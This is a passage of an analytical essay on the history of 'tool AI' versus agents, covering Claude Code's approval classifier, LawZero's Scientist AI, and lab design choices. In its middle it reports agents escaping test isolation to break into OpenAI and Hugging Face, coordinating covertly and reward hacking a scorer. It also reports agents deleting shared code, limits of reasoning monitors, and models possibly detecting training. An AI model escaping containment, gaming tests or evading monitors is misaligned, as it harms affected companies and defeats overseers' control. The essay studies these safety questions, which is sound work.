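Outside the experiment, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with all permission checks disabled, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. Another Anthropic study, described by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that people in their first 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Some of that difference may arise because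 people who dislike working this way are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Other findings from the same study complicate the prediction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users. In Drexler's terms, they had moved from participating in the work to monitoring it. When Claude Code presented a plan for the whole task before starting, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of the individual requests.

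That result somewhat supports Karnofsky. The tool he described would show a plan and its likely effects, then wait for the user to decide. People seem to read plans, perhaps because a plan, unlike a single command, is about what they want rather than how a computer works. However, many of the rejected plans were probably just unhelpful, so the 39% doesn't show how often people would notice a dangerous one. A plan also doesn't list every command the agent will run.

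### Replacing the person who approves

Anthropic gave the job to another model, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. In auto mode, the classifier checks each action that could do real damage. If it blocks one, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans.

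The classifier did far better than the testers on the same dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If Anthropic had used both checks together, the testers would have blocked only six commands beyond the 937 that the classifier blocked, which suggests that a tired person adds almost nothing to the classifier.

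A careful human reviewer might catch more than the classifier does. When Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17% of them. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. Anthropic admitted that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

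Anthropic set Claude Code's original limit as a precaution and based its replacement on experience. The company keeps a log of things its agents have done wrong internally. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and in another it tried to alter a live database. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions like these. It also had a commercial reason for the replacement, since business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

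Users could always let Claude Code run without supervision, but until August 2026 the default settings for new users required a person to approve each important action. Gwern had expected people to drop this check because it slowed the work and because they would do it badly. Anthropic's reasons for changing the default included both.

### The July break-in

The most serious accident of this period happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test computers were supposed to have no route to the internet, but the agents found one and broke into part of OpenAI's own research system, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese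 news report.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an attack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working alone. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

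People in the 2012 debate would have recognised parts of this. The writers on oracles had doubted that isolation would hold a capable system, and WebGPT's developers had warned that such a system might get around restrictions on its web access. But the writers on oracles were mostly imagining a machine with plans for the world. These agents were working towards a better score on a test, more like the boat circling in the lagoon. Unlike the boat, they were good at breaking into computers.

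If a tool had needed a person's approval for each command, nothing could have reached Hugging Face without it, which supports Karnofsky's claim about safety. But 1,200 agents working for days produce far more commands than OpenAI's staff could read, and the experiment with Claude Code suggests that their reviews would have become less reliable after the first 50. OpenAI was also trying to find out what its models could do by themselves, which it couldn't have learned from a version that stopped at every step.

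OpenAI had limits in place before July. It isolated the test and used programs to monitor its models for bad behaviour. But it concentrated the monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had anticipated the danger but underestimated it.

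The company then accepted much greater disruption to its research. It stopped its most advanced models from working in its research system wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restarted each kind of work only after checking it. It paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools for models at or above a certain level of ability. This monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

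Part of the new monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, the kind of inspection Karnofsky had counted on in 2012. Fortune (2026) pointed out that research by Anthropic and others had found that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

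OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the break-in, and the other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI wrote those rules before it had such a model, so this part of its response came from reasoning in advance. But that reasoning was about what a model can do, and would apply to a tool that explained an attack to a criminal as much as to an agent that carried one out.

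### Training without the live web

OpenAI did not immediately take its training off the internet after July. On 20 September 2026, an agent practising web searches got past its network restrictions and sent questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person was looking into it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

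Later that month OpenAI announced that it would do all training of its most advanced models without live web access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now search a saved copy of the web instead. OpenAI said the rule would last until it had better safeguards. It based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and repeated the policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic had removed live internet access from its internal tests on 9 October.

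WebGPT's developers connected their model to the live web in 2021, but they wanted stronger proof of safety before anyone did the same with a more capable model. OpenAI came close to adopting that principle in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

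The idea was about five years old and came from people who had read the literature on oracles, but OpenAI acted on it only after two of its own systems had escaped. If the written argument had been enough, OpenAI would have adopted the rule when models became good at hacking, not a month after the second escape. Most likely, OpenAI took the remedy from the earlier thinking and adopted it because of the accidents. By then it also had ordinary reasons to act, because its software had broken into another company's systems.

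This was a real sacrifice for safety. It concerned what an AI may do by itself, so it was closer to the tool/agent argument than most of what laboratories did in these years. Yet OpenAI kept training agents, with better containment, rather than building something that only advises or adopting a design like Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed in 2025 as an alternative to agents.

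OpenAI also confines its models most tightly while they are learning, and gives them more freedom when they start work. According to 日本時事新聞, once a model has passed a safety review, OpenAI's staff can use it for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. An oracle, by contrast, was supposed to stay confined for as long as people used it.

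## 2025 to 2026: new proposals for AI that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make language models possible, wanted developers to build an alternative to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals.

Bengio and his co-authors argued that an AI needs intelligence, goals and some way of affecting the world before people can lose control of it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can't carry out a plan. Removing any one of the three should be enough to prevent loss of control, but they wanted a margin for error. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate the goals and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

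Like some critics of RLHF, Bengio and his colleagues think the usual training gives models goals, and they blame the imitation of people as well as the rewards. Bengio later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same criticism to chat assistants, arguing that training a model to please people makes it sensitive to the effects of its own words, which leads to flattery and perhaps to goals that nobody intended. By that standard, ChatGPT was not quite a tool even when it could only write text.

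### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories that could explain a fixed collection of data. It weights each theory by how short it is and how well it fits:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(the data, if the theory is true)

If two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets more weight. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits without helping to explain the data.

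The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally it would take the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. There are far too many theories for that, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from examples that the world model generates.

The system also has to separate facts from what people write. If the data include the sentence "This bridge is safe", the system takes as fact only that somebody wrote it. The theories also have to account for whether the writer was honest. A base model would continue the text as a person might, but Scientist AI would estimate how likely the bridge is to hold.

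### A forecast that changes the election

Training adjusts only the network's parameters, and the objective depends only on the fixed data and the rule for weighting theories, so what people do after reading an answer never affects the score. Bengio and colleagues mention election forecasts as a case where this matters.

Suppose Rivera is running for mayor, and her supporters will campaign only if they think she can win. If a published forecast gives her a 60% chance, they campaign, and her chance becomes 60%. If it gives her 5%, they stay at home, and her chance becomes 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a forecaster who is scored after the election does better on average with the second, because a nearly certain result is easier to predict. Under the error formula for text prediction, the average error is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.67 for the 60% forecast. Over many elections,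 scoring forecasters this way would favour forecasts that make the result nearly certain.

Bengio and colleagues would instead have the system estimate Rivera's chance of winning if its output were deleted before anyone saw it. The forecast can't change that chance, so there is a single answer, say 40%. But that answer assumes nobody reads it. Once a newspaper prints the 40%, her supporters react, and the figure may no longer be right. A second copy of the system could estimate the effect of publication, and withhold the forecast if it would sway the election.

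These imaginary premises can also go wrong. The probability of an answer given a premise is:

P(answer and premise) / P(premise)

If the premise contradicts the data, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, including one that influences people. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system refuse questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

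### Checking an agent's actions

Scientists could use the system to compare explanations and choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues also want it to serve as a guardrail, a program that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting some old files to free up space. Under a theory with 90% of the weight, nobody needs the files, and the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under another theory, with the remaining 10%, the files are a hospital's only backup, and the chance of serious harm is 40%. The guardrail averages the two:

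0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 4.1%

If the hospital sets the threshold at 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A checker that used only the likelier theory would have reported 0.1% and let the agent continue. The hospital still has to choose the threshold, and at 5% the agent would delete the files.

Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail because they accept that people may build agents despite the risks. They say it has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent could find harmful plans that the guardrail doesn't recognise. A group that wants to make agents safe this way therefore has to keep pace with the companies building them. It also has to improve on the safeguards those companies already use, such as the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code.

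### What it changes in the old argument

Bengio and colleagues, who are trying to build a system, cite *Thinking inside the box* when they explain its basic design, which they describe as similar to earlier ideas for AI oracles. This is stronger evidence that the debate influenced a design than anything OpenAI or Anthropic published about their chat assistants.

Bostrom's oracle might have goals, so its operators would have to confine it, whereas Bengio and his co-authors want to train Scientist AI so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences. Karnofsky's tool had no goals either, but he expected programmers to write it by hand and know what each line did. Scientist AI depends on a neural network, and nobody can yet inspect a large network and confirm that it has no goals. The tool also searched for the best action, while Scientist AI mostly estimates the probability of a given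 statement. Its designers accept that asking it for plans would bring back some of the danger.

The design best addresses Yudkowsky's warning about programs that benefit from misleading people. Training never scores an answer by its effects, so the system gains nothing by telling a patient that there is no cure. His doubts about explanations are harder to resolve. Users could ask for more detail about any step in an argument, but Bengio and colleagues expect many of the network's quick estimates to remain hard to interpret, like a physicist's intuitions about flowing water.

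Yudkowsky had also complained that Karnofsky named the hard parts of his program without saying how they worked. Scientist AI has mathematical definitions for its main parts, which is progress. But by 2025, researchers had used the methods for generating theories only on narrow problems, with networks much smaller than the leading language models.

The design also does not prevent anyone from building Tallinn's "master program". Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could put Scientist AI in such a loop. They want guardrails to make this harder, but think preventing it also requires laws and international agreements.

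The Scientist AI proposal includes a partial reply to Gwern's claim that a system learns more when it can choose its data. Suppose two theories about why a battery fails are equally likely. We learn nothing by leaving the battery on a shelf if both theories predict the same result. Heating it would show which theory is wrong if only one predicts that it will fail. Scientist AI could recommend the second experiment, and people could carry it out. The system would then get much of the benefit of choosing its data, but it would have to wait for people to run the experiment, and Gwern expected companies to remove that delay.

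### A safety argument with two unknown numbers

A network might still develop a goal by accident during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to show that this is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. They call a network dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a chosen limit. They prove that:

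P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ *C* × *R*

All the untrained, randomly generated networks can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

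The authors expect *R* to be tiny because large harms usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the system is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that is gradually harming 100 users. To let this happen, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of networks would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

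They give this number only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. The number, however, depends heavily on that assumption. A network that wrongly believed this kind of reply was harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so such a network could be far more common than the calculation suggests.

They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a network for what happens after people use its answers, so only coincidence would push training towards the dangerous networks. But nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Experiments could refute the argument by finding too many dangerous networks, but they could not prove that there are few enough. The proof is short, and how much it reassures us depends almost entirely on these two numbers.

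Small risks can also add up. In this version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose it blocks only answers that would at least double the odds. An answer that raises them by 5% gets through. So would 100 such answers, but if their effects compound, together they multiply the odds of harm by about 130. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check the total risk separately.

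Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. They call this a very difficult question and leave it to people. A definition good enough to withstand heavy optimisation, they say, would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They hope a rougher definition will do, because it guides only the guardrail and is never a training goal. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system.

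The design would be hard to adopt. It rules out rewarding the network for results in the world, which laboratories have relied on to train their best agents. A company that switched to it would have to find another way to teach a model to finish 40-step tasks.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to support LawZero, the organization announced (LawZero, 2026).

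Its published work is still mostly theory. The July safety argument lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims, but gives no finished method for meeting them. It leaves testing that software and several assumptions about language to future work.

The research that LawZero lists includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered perfectly. Developers use one of the disturbances, called dropout, in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a reason to be cautious about tests of ordinary models, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work.

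LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a similar plan to add LawZero's methods to models from companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. A LawZero employee said a completely new model might come "maybe at the end".

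In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed to make the first guardrail by adapting an existing language model, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. Starting this way is practical, but it may postpone the design's distinctive part, because an adapted model has already learned to imitate people, which is one of the dangers they wanted to avoid.

LawZero is also working on agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes "agentic extensions" as the direction of the organisation's current research. Ordinary software would take the actions, and the predictor would check them. The predictor would still have no goals, but people would use it to run agents as well as to replace them.

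### Tool AI as a legal limit

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked governments to stop companies from building AGI and to encourage tool AI instead. He did not expect companies to adopt better designs without government action.

Aguirre was most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He thought people could manage AI that was strong in one or two of these, and he called such systems tools. Applied to some familiar examples, the test gives these results:

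| System | Autonomous? | General? | Highly capable at its tasks? | A tool in Aguirre's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chat assistant that only writes text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that can do most office work unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

This is a much wider category than Karnofsky's, since the driverless taxi is an agent in the older debate.

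Aguirre proposed limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be liable for harm those systems caused, even without proof of negligence. Narrower or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules.

Liability addresses the competitive pressure towards agents more directly than a new design could. A company that saves a million dollars by removing human checks may restore them if it expects to pay two million for the resulting accidents. The computing limits are less targeted because they apply to tools as much as to agents, and they restrict less each year as developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. All of these measures also depend on rival countries adopting similar ones, because companies could otherwise move the work abroad.

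### Obedience or values

Microsoft accepts that its models will act. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

OpenAI's agents did the opposite in the July break-in. A rule like Microsoft's works only if training supports it. Rewarding a model only for passing tests encourages reward hacking. To follow such a rule, the developer would have to detect cheating and score it below an honest failure.

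In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic considered a stricter kind of obedience, in which an AI is trained to care only about following an outside authority, such as its developer or a rulebook. Such an AI would refuse to help with a biological weapon because the rules forbid it, not because it cared about the victims. Anthropic acknowledged that this approach has an advantage, since an AI without values of its own has less reason to resist human control.

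Anthropic worried that if an AI trained only to obey, without values of its own, stopped obeying in some unusual situation, it would have no other ethics to fall back on. Training for obedience and indifference might also produce worse traits in other areas. And people have long experience of human-like minds and hardly any of minds without values, so Anthropic did not want to move further from the familiar kind than necessary. It chose a compromise in which Claude has values but gives priority to not undermining human oversight, in case the training got the values wrong. Anthropic admitted that this carries some of the risks of both approaches.

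People who prefer explicit rules, including some at OpenAI, reply with good reason that a society can debate a rule, adopt it and expect everyone to follow it, including those who disagreed. It is much harder to debate a model's judgment in advance, or to tell afterwards whether the model broke a rule or weighed considerations differently.

Asking whether AI should be only a tool therefore raises two questions, whether it should act and whether it should have values. Bengio would answer no to both. Anthropic argues for values in a system it already expects to act, so its worry about an AI that stops obeying applies more to an agent without values than to a predictor that only returns probabilities. The two sides disagree more directly about whether AI should be like people. Anthropic thinks a human-like character is safer because people understand it, while Bengio and his colleagues think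 imitating people is one way an AI could come to deceive others and try to preserve itself.

### What has reached a frontier model

By early December 2026, only Anthropic's constitution had shaped one of the most advanced models, because Anthropic uses it to train Claude. Safety reasoning clearly affected a basic choice in this case, but the choice was about Claude's values rather than whether to build agents. Anthropic sold agents before it published the constitution and still does.

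Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Governments had not imposed the limits Aguirre proposed. LawZero had the money to begin testing Scientist AI at a larger scale, but the companies whose agents it hopes to check were still training their models on results.

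## Developers inside and outside the debate compared

OpenAI and Anthropic had founders who knew the argument for tool AI, and both companies ended up selling agents. To see whether the argument affected what they did before then, we can compare them with developers who had less contact with it. If the case for tools was influential, people who knew it should have started with systems that give advice and stayed with them longer than others did. If the replies by Yudkowsky and Gwern had more effect, people who knew the debate might have turned to agents sooner.

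Google and Meta are the best candidates for comparison because each built a chat system before ChatGPT made them popular: Google built LaMDA, and Meta built BlenderBot. Three Chinese companies also released well-known systems in 2025: DeepSeek's R1 model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Butterfly Effect's Manus agent.

| Developer | What link did it have to the debate? | What did it build, in what order? |
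|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | A founder discussed the ideas online, and Tallinn sat on its board | Game-playing agents (2013), language model (2021), chat with search (2022) |
| OpenAI | Amodei was on the 2011 call, and Karnofsky joined the board | Game and browser agents (2016), language models (2018), chat assistant (2022), trained agents (2025) |
| Anthropic | Amodei co-founded it, and Tallinn invested | Chat assistant (2021 in research, 2023 as a product), computer-using agent (2024) |
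| Google's LaMDA team | Weak, through a few individuals | Chat model (2020), chat with search and other software (2022) |
| Meta | Weak; its chief AI scientist knew the wider fears and rejected them | Chat model (2020), chat with search (2021), public release of BlenderBot 3 (2022) |
| DeepSeek | None known | Chat assistant (2023), reasoning model that answers questions (2025), then agents |
| Moonshot AI | None known | Chat assistant (2023), model trained to act (2025) |
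| Butterfly Effect | None known | Agent built on other companies' models (2025) |

DeepMind and OpenAI, which both had close links to the debate, built agents first, while the chatbot teams at Google and Meta started with conversation. If the case for tools had guided the people who heard it, we would expect the opposite. The pattern fits better with the idea that the replies to that case pushed people towards agents, but DeepMind was already building agents before the replies appeared.

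### Why DeepMind started with agents

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, and in 2011 he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. According to TIME, he often raised the risks of AGI with people to see how they reacted, and many found the subject "completely bonkers".

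Legg also had a theory of intelligence that made agents the natural thing to build. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every possible environment μ, such as a game. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count more, but an agent has to do well in a great many environments to get a high score. On this definition, predicting well is useful only if it leads to actions that earn more reward.

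In 2011 Legg said that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind's first famous result, two years later, was an agent that learned Atari games from screen pixels. The 2012 exchange can't be the source of DeepMind's preference for agents, because Legg had published his definition of intelligence five years before Karnofsky's post.

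The debate could still have changed DeepMind's course later, and Tallinn was the person best placed to raise it there. He was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). But he was unlikely to recommend a machine that only reports as a safe alternative. He had told Karnofsky that such a machine would be inherently unstable because someone could so easily connect it to a program that acts.

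Legg's worry about AI gave him no clear reason to avoid agents either. He thought safety was a chicken-and-egg problem because people couldn't make human-level AI safe without knowing how it would work. Some theory might help, but he expected abstract analysis to be shaky until researchers had something concrete to analyse. This view is compatible with both worrying about AI and building it.

### DeepMind turns to language

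DeepMind's researchers came much closer to the tool/agent argument in March 2021. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguished "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf, from "language agents", which can only produce text. They called *Thinking inside the box* "foundational" for their work, though they considered existing language models as well as the superhuman oracles it describes.

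Kenton and colleagues argued that a system limited to text may be safer than one that acts, because it has less ability to take control of its surroundings. They repeated the warning that a clever enough system might persuade its operators to give it more freedom, and admitted that anyone could connect its text to machinery. But a more restricted system seemed easier to control, which they gave as a reason to work on aligning language agents first.

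No other document from a major laboratory in these years comes as close to citing the argument for tools as a reason for a choice. However, the choice was about which systems safety researchers should study, and there was also a more ordinary reason for it. After GPT-3, rapid progress in language was hard to ignore, and software spreads faster than robots.

Kenton and colleagues also argued against complacency about systems that only speak. They traced this complacency partly to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, which focused on autonomous agents because systems that speak or recommend seemed to have relatively little potential to cause harm. Amodei was training agents at OpenAI that year. So he apparently accepted a central premise of the case for tools, that advice is less dangerous than action, without concluding that he should build tools.

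In *Scaling Language Models*, published in December 2021, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues described Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model. They called the development of safe AI "a central motivation" of their work. They thought that because people explain subtle wishes to each other in language, machines would need to take part in such discussions to learn what people want. They also mentioned debate and other methods in which language models help people to supervise AI. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same safety reasoning at OpenAI in 2019, and Geoffrey Irving brought some of it with him when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on Gopher.

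Sparrow, DeepMind's chat system of September 2022, continued this work. Three of the six people who wrote about language agents, including Irving, helped build it. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. They trained it with RLHF, using people's choices of the best of several replies. They also gave other people one rule each and asked them to make Sparrow break it, then used these attempts to train an extra reward model to predict whether a reply breaks a given rule.

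After this training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow could also search Google and show the user the evidence it found, which supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Searching was the only thing it could do besides talk. Its rules against false statements, such as a claim to have taken an action in the real world, made it honest about its limits but didn't create them.

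Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue partly to gain experience for later, when people might supervise other AI systems by discussing those systems' behaviour with a machine. They had found that such judgments can be hard. When they discussed whether one of Sparrow's replies about finding a boyfriend was good, one researcher made a mistake, a second corrected it, and another noticed a flaw that both had missed. The team hoped that a capable dialogue system could one day supply such corrections.

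This was a safety reason for a basic design choice, but it had nothing to do with keeping AI from acting. The discussions could just as well be about an agent. DeepMind was also still building agents. Four months before Sparrow, it presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

### LaMDA and BlenderBot 3

Google's chatbot researchers had some connection to the debate. In the transcript published by Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks of Google telling AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had helped start a conference with the Singularity Institute, was one of the many people who wrote the LaMDA paper. Others on the team had no obvious connection to the debate, and the team's stated reasons for LaMDA's design would make sense to someone who had never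 heard of tool AI.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) calls chat "one of the most interesting applications" of language models and treats that as reason enough to build a chat model. Google had already published a chat model called Meena in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. The LaMDA researchers found that making models larger improved the quality of conversation but did much less for safety or factual accuracy. They tried to improve all three with LaMDA.

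To make LaMDA more accurate, they trained it to check its own drafts. In their example, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne:

1. LaMDA drafts a reply, which includes the claim that Gascoigne inspired the painter Miró.
2. It then writes a query about the two artists, and ordinary software sends this to a search system, a calculator and a translator.
3. The software returns a short extract about Gascoigne's career, which doesn't mention any influence on Miró.
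4. LaMDA can send another query or write its reply. Here it repeats the query, gets a second extract, and replaces the claim with a fact about Gascoigne's interest in Japanese flower arrangement.

LaMDA called other software in a loop, as WebGPT did, and gave the user only an answer. Thoppilan and colleagues limited it to four queries in one example, only to prevent an endless loop. They also mentioned earlier work by other researchers that trained a model to use cinema-booking software, but did not suggest that such actions needed special caution. Most of the dangers they discussed concerned what LaMDA might say, such as biased remarks, harmful suggestions or impersonating someone.

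Meta went through similar steps. Its first BlenderBot appeared in 2020, and the second, which could search the internet, followed in 2021, some months before WebGPT. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, described a third version that determines before each reply whether to search and whether to use stored notes from earlier in the conversation. Search made a large difference on recent events, where BlenderBot 3 gave the more up-to-date answer 82% of the time when compared with InstructGPT, which could draw only on its training text.

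The teams with weaker links to the debate also built a text predictor first, then a chatbot, and then gave the chatbot a way to look things up. Prediction gave them fluent text, and search filled in missing facts and updated old ones. These benefits are enough to explain the order without the argument for tool AI.

Developers inside and outside the debate used human judgments differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trained chat models in 2022 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that neither LaMDA nor BlenderBot 3 used reinforcement learning. Google had LaMDA write several replies, removed those that a classifier judged unsafe, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to seem. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 to copy better responses that people had suggested.

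This is the clearest difference in design between the two groups, and it fits the history of RLHF, which safety researchers did much to develop. It supports the claim that some other safety reasoning shaped chat assistants, but not the claim about tools, because critics in the debate thought reinforcement learning made models more like agents. The difference was also one of degree, since researchers elsewhere had applied human preferences to chatbots by 2020, and it soon disappeared as other companies adopted RLHF.

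### DeepSeek, Manus and Kimi K2

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning and then answers, without taking any action. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without giving it any human reasoning to copy. A program rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, code that ran properly and work in the right format.

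R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added examples of more conversational reasoning and several further stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes the last stage as meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. Safety thus affected how R1 behaved, but the choice to reward answers is more simply explained by how easily a program can check a mathematical answer. DeepSeek soon turned to agents, introducing its V3.1 model in August 2025 as a first step towards "the agent era".

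Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 and promised that it would get things done while the user rested. Manus worked on a computer in the cloud, without asking the user to approve each step. The company wrote a scaffold around existing models, Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, rather than training a large model from scratch. Anthropic's founders had known the arguments about tools and agents for years, but that gave them little control over what a customer would build with their model.

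By 2025, agency had become a selling point. Moonshot advertised Kimi K2 in July of that year as a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, and trained it on many tasks that involve using other software. It called its technical report "Open agentic intelligence". *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, cites that report and another 2025 report from China with "agentic" in its title.

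OpenAI released Operator and Anthropic released Claude Code about five months before Kimi K2 came out. Money, computing power and the time it takes to follow a competitor can easily explain a gap that short. Like the American companies, the Chinese companies first built models that answered questions and then models that took actions, and they didn't need a safety argument for either step.

### Release, permissions and testing

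Even if the debate didn't change the basic design of language models, it might have made developers more careful about releasing them, but this effect is hard to see in the decisions they made in 2022. DeepMind kept Sparrow private, while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google and Meta, which had weaker links to the debate, also differed. Google held LaMDA back from general use until after ChatGPT came out, while Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults and published the model.

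Anthropic provides the best evidence that the debate affected when models were released. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. That would have been a sacrifice, because OpenAI got the public's attention first. But Tallinn had led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and he was praising it as the most careful of the laboratories. Google's delay also shows that a company can hold back a chatbot for other reasons, such as protecting its search business and reputation.

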